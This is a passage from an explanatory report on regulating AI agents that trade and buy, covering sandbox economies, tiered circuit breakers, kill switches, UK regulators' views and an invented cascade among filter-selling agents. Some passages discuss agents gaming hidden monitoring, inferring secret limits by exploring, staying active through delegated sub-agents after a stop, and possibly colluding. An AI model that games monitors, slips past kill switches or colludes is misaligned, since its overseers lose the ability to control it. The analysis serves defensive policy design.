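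Firms can at least make their caps depend on market conditions. For instance, a firm could limit each trial to 1% of the shares on offer near the best price. With 10,000 shares on offer, the agent could buy 100. With 500, it could buy only five, and with fewer than 100 it would have to stop. The EU standard already requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as liquidity changes, and ESMA considers it good practice to measure the impact of orders during the day and update pre-trade limits accordingly.

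A cap like this limits what the agent learns about thin markets, where its estimates are probably least reliable. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because a trial there is also most likely to harm others. The agent would need a fixed, well-tested rule for those conditions instead of working one out as prices fall.

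## Rules for economies of AI agents

The tests, limits and halts described so far are rules for financial markets. AI agents are also starting to buy ordinary goods and services for people and businesses, often where no exchange can halt trading. Researchers and regulators are asking which financial rules could work there, and whether financial markets need new rules too.

### What agents do now

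Financial firms use AI agents widely but rarely let them trade. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of British firms in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

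In a survey of about 100 firms, fewer than one in ten expected their agents to execute trades within a year, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarised a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The exact percentages are uncertain because the survey was small and firms described their own practices. But traders also told the trade publication Risk.net in November 2026 that agentic trading was far off.

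Consumers' agents are moving faster. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the purchases. By December, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse could act or buy things for their users. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that research for the FCA suggests about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set.

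Many financial firms also depend on the same suppliers. 凤凰网 reports that in the October survey, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. An update from one supplier could therefore change the behavior of many firms' agents on the same day, including how they explore.

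### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants bid against each other, and the one that gives way receives compensation in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on something its user wants more.

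The paper uses "sandbox" more broadly than usual, to cover markets that grew by accident as well as deliberate experiments. It classifies these economies by their origin and by their permeability, which is how much events inside and outside the economy can affect each other.

| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Built on purpose | A test market using play money | A market with controlled links to real money |
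| Grew by accident | Agents that have practical trouble dealing with people | Agents trading freely with people and firms |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, if nothing changes, a large agent economy will grow by accident and be open to the human economy. They warn that something like the 2010 flash crash could then spill over into the wider economy. But they say a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since its value comes from what agents can do outside it.

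A separate currency for agents would partly contain the damage from a cascade. Suppose 10,000 firms each put $5,000 into one. If the currency collapses, the firms together lose at most the $50 million they put in, however fast the agents trade. That limit disappears if agents can top up their balances from the firms' bank accounts, or if firms borrow against the currency. Even a strict limit on financial losses wouldn't prevent other harm, such as a factory running out of parts because its agent can no longer pay for them.

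Permeability is also hard to control because it depends on everyone's choices. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. This protects a bank's own accounts, but customers who want agents to pay their bills can switch banks, and a bank that expects this has less reason to restrict access. The paper calls this a collective action problem, and it is a good argument for common rules.

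### Tiered circuit breakers

Much the same group at Google DeepMind later set out rules for such markets in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. The researchers think such a system may first emerge from a network of more limited agents that pass work to one another. Several of their safeguards would also apply to a price cascade.

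One possible rule is a circuit breaker with several levels. The mildest level raises transaction costs or limits requests, either for particular fast-moving agents or for one part of the market. The strongest pauses all non-essential agent activity. Possible triggers include volatility, a rapid increase in how often agents transact, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. After a halt, full activity resumes once the anomaly has been diagnosed and, if necessary, fixed.

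The levels improve on a single threshold because a small problem need not stop the whole market. But the paper sets no numerical thresholds for the breakers, and its triggers would catch some cascades much better than others. A breaker triggered by a surge in transactions would have tripped during the E-mini crash, but not when the book's price rose to $23 million, because nobody bought it. A breaker for agents should therefore monitor prices and offers as well as purchases.

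A pause in trading needs a deadline as well as an investigation, because waiting to find the cause could keep a market closed for a long time. The official inquiry into the Treasury market turmoil of October 2014, for example, found no single cause.

The paper also considers small taxes on interactions between agents, to discourage floods of requests and rapid probing. In principle, a tax could make an exploring agent pay for the risk it creates for others. With the invented crash figures used earlier, the right tax would be $1,000 a trial, but nobody knows the real amount. A tax that rises during a crash would also fall on buyers whose orders could end the crash. The paper acknowledges that such taxes have downsides.

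Circuit breakers are part of market design, the first of four layers of defence. The others are safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation. The layers work best together if they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the failures are independent, all four miss the same event once in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same faulty data, they could all miss the same one in ten. In a similar case at Citigroup, missing market data weakened two separate checks.

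Stopping an agent is harder when it has delegated work to other agents. If an agent asks five others for help and each of them asks five more, a switch that stops only the first agent leaves 30 running. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for systems that track delegated tasks across the sandbox, and for safe ways to restart them.

Agents might also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. They would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. An ordinary exploratory purchase that happens to start a cascade may be neither malicious nor negligent, so the bond would do little to discourage it.

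Finally, the paper proposes hiding details of the monitoring system from agents so that they cannot game it. A learner could still work out a fixed limit by exploring, as it could with secret circuit-breaker thresholds. Secrecy also makes it harder for careful owners to stay within the limits.

### The Bank of England's concerns

The Bank of England has concentrated on agents that might trade financial assets. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, imagines "Val", a trading program that learns to estimate what assets are worth. If Val does better than people, investors will move money to programs like it and human traders will leave. Prices may then be more accurate in calm periods, but Hall suspects that the remaining traders will be more alike and amplify shocks more.

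Hall also pointed out that neural networks can react strongly to tiny changes in their inputs. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered an image of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network identified it as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny price change could similarly switch a program from "buy" to "strong sell". If so, even a small exploratory order might set off a large sale. The researchers deliberately searched for a change that would fool the network, so the experiment does not show how often a chance change would have the same effect.

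Hall called for extensive training, internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. Managers would remain responsible for a complex program even if it behaved differently from the simplified explanation they had relied on. A stop limit that makes an agent sell after a certain loss can amplify a fall, as stop-loss orders do, but one that only blocks new purchases avoids this.

In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could in future collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

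In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of controls similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested researching them with Project Logos, the simulated market described earlier, but did not propose a rule. She also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

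A market-wide kill switch for AI would have to identify which orders came from AI agents, and it could remove the buyers a falling market needs. In the Treasury market in October 2014, for instance, switching off every automated firm would have removed much of the liquidity. Halting all trading avoids having to identify AI orders, but it also stops people who might buy.

The Financial Policy Committee's November 2026 assessment found that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions. According to Business Quarter, the committee warned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*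 (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

Human approval is a weak safeguard at these speeds. The AI Consortium, a group of experts that the Bank and the FCA brought together, is concerned that agents could act faster than staff can report a problem to someone with the power to stop them. Suppose an agent makes one decision a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The firm would need 30 reviewers working at once to keep up with that one agent. People can approve unusually large transactions, but automatic limits have to deal with the rest.

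### The case for existing rules

The FCA has said it does not plan extra regulations for AI, because its existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks and detailed rules would give firms less flexibility. The two frameworks that matter most for agents are the senior managers regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator would apply both to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

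UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, argues against adding more regulation prematurely. It wants regulators to address specific uncertainties so that these do not slow useful products.

Good evidence supports part of this argument. Hard limits like Citigroup's work whether a person or a learning agent sends the order. Detailed rules can also go out of date, as the thresholds of the first US circuit breakers did when share prices rose.

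But rules for individual firms can miss the combined effect of many firms' agents selling at once. The FCA's *Mills Review*, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, says that greater autonomy shifts the risk from harm within one firm toward harm across the system, but it advises against rushing to write rules. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises the main reasons for concern as shared models, data and infrastructure, which could make firms' agents act alike or fail together.

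Existing financial rules may not cover every company involved. An agent that buys office supplies is not trading securities, and its developer may not be a financial firm. According to Lewis Silkin, the Mills Review recommends considering whether the boundaries of financial regulation still make sense as these services develop.

In October 2026, the FCA planned a framework covering agents' identity, the authority their users give them, accountability and how they carry out transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A month later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

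The Bank also rejects the charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that it is taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It replied that it was running simulations and analysing scenarios, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). That seems a reasonable way to prepare while few agents trade, provided the Bank decides in advance what evidence would lead it to act.

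Existing rules seem adequate for one firm's faulty trading agent, if the firm follows them. They seem less adequate when agents at many firms behave in correlated ways, because someone has to see the agents' combined activity before they can limit it.

### Exchanges and agent networks

Financial circuit breakers depend on things that an open network of agents may not have.

| | Stock exchange | Open agent network |
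|---|---|---|
| Rules | One rulebook for all members | Different rules on each website or service |
| Participants | The exchange knows its members | One owner may run many agents under different names |
| Prices | Public prices for identical shares | Often private prices for goods that differ |
| Restarting | An auction finds one price | No common procedure |
| Mistaken trades | The exchange can cancel some | Depends on the seller or website |

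*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tamper-proof records of agents' actions and a register that links each agent to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create. These would help investigators trace a cascade. They would also let a limit apply to an owner's agents as a group, so the owner could not get around it by splitting requests among ten agents.

Trading is harder to restart among AI agents than on a stock exchange. An exchange can restart trading with an auction because every share of a company is the same, so buyers need to compare only prices. A buyer choosing between two repair services also cares about dates, quality and guarantees. Cancelling transactions is difficult too. If an agent buys a machine, books delivery and hires an installer, cancelling only the purchase leaves the agent's owner paying for two useless services.

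Online marketplaces sit between an exchange and an open network. They can set rules for all their sellers and suspend accounts. Payment companies could apply spending limits across many marketplaces, but they do not see agents that only ask for prices.

A possible advantage of an open network is that a price change may not reach everyone at once. In the learning games described earlier, agents settled more easily when each dealt with only a few others. But limiting agents to a few partners conflicts with another aim in Breeden's speech, to avoid separate "walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems develop different ways for agents to transact. Common standards would make it easier for customers to switch and for regulators to trace transactions, but they could also help a cascade spread.

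### A buying agent and ten sellers

An invented case shows how the limits might work. A company needs 100 water filters, which cost $20 each. To learn how the price depends on order size, its buying agent asks each of ten sellers' agents for quotes on 30 quantities, making 300 requests in one minute. The sellers' agents mistake this for strong demand and raise their prices by 1%, to $20.20.

The ten agents also watch each other, and each round of price rises leads to another round 0.6 times as large. On its own, this would take the price to $20.50. But 90 other sellers' agents copy the increases, and the first ten respond to them too, which raises the loop gain from 0.6 to 1.1. At one round a second, the price passes $31 after 20 seconds, even though nobody has bought a filter.

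**A rate limit on requests** would act first. If the buyer may send each seller only five requests a minute, the sellers together receive 50 in the first minute. Assuming they react in proportion, the first price rise is 0.17%. With a loop gain of 0.6, the limit would be enough, since the total rise would be only about 0.4%. With a gain of 1.1, the limit only delays the cascade, and the price passes $31 after about 38 seconds. Sellers or a marketplace could impose the limit. An honest buyer would need six minutes to collect all 30 quotes from each seller, which matters little for filters but could matter for something that sells out quickly.

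A marketplace could also limit how often sellers change their prices. With one change an hour, the same 20 rounds would take most of a day, so people would have time to notice. This seems the best first measure because the marketplace doesn't have to know the right price. But sellers whose costs rise suddenly would have to sell at a loss for up to an hour or withdraw the product. An hour between changes would be far too long for electricity or last-minute hotel rooms.

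**A spending cap** takes effect only when the agent tries to buy. The company could limit the order to $2,500, so its agent would not pay more than $25 a filter. The company or its payment provider can set the cap without anyone else's agreement. The cap protects the company, but it doesn't prevent the requests that started the cascade, because they were free. It could also block an urgent purchase during a real shortage.

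Charging for requests would make exploration cost money. At one cent each, the buyer's 300 requests would cost $3, which is unlikely to change its behaviour. But a seller's agent that checks 99 rivals every second would pay about $3,600 an hour, so it would have a strong reason to check less often. It could avoid most of the charge if a website listed all the prices on one page. Without such a page, small sellers would know less about their rivals' prices, and competition might weaken.

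**A price band** of 10% would stop the rise at $22, about eight seconds after it began. The marketplace would need a recent reference price and a way to decide which filters count as the same product. If a factory fire raised the cost of a filter to $23, sellers would stop offering filters at $22 and buyers would face a shortage. Sellers might also get around the band by charging more for delivery.

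**A pause** could stop automatic price changes for 15 minutes while people and agents continued to buy at the current prices. This would disrupt legitimate trade less than closing the marketplace, but the loop gain would still be 1.1 when the pause ended. The marketplace could require a person to restart each of the 90 copying programs, which would keep the gain near 0.6 until their owners had checked them. It would first have to work out which programs were copying, and some sellers with harmless programs would probably have to wait too.

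If the sellers list the same filters on three marketplaces, pausing one marketplace leaves their agents free to react to prices on the other two. The marketplaces would have to agree on a shared pause, or a regulator with authority over all three would have to order one. US stock exchanges coordinate their market-wide halts, but they have common rules and a common regulator in place before a crisis begins.
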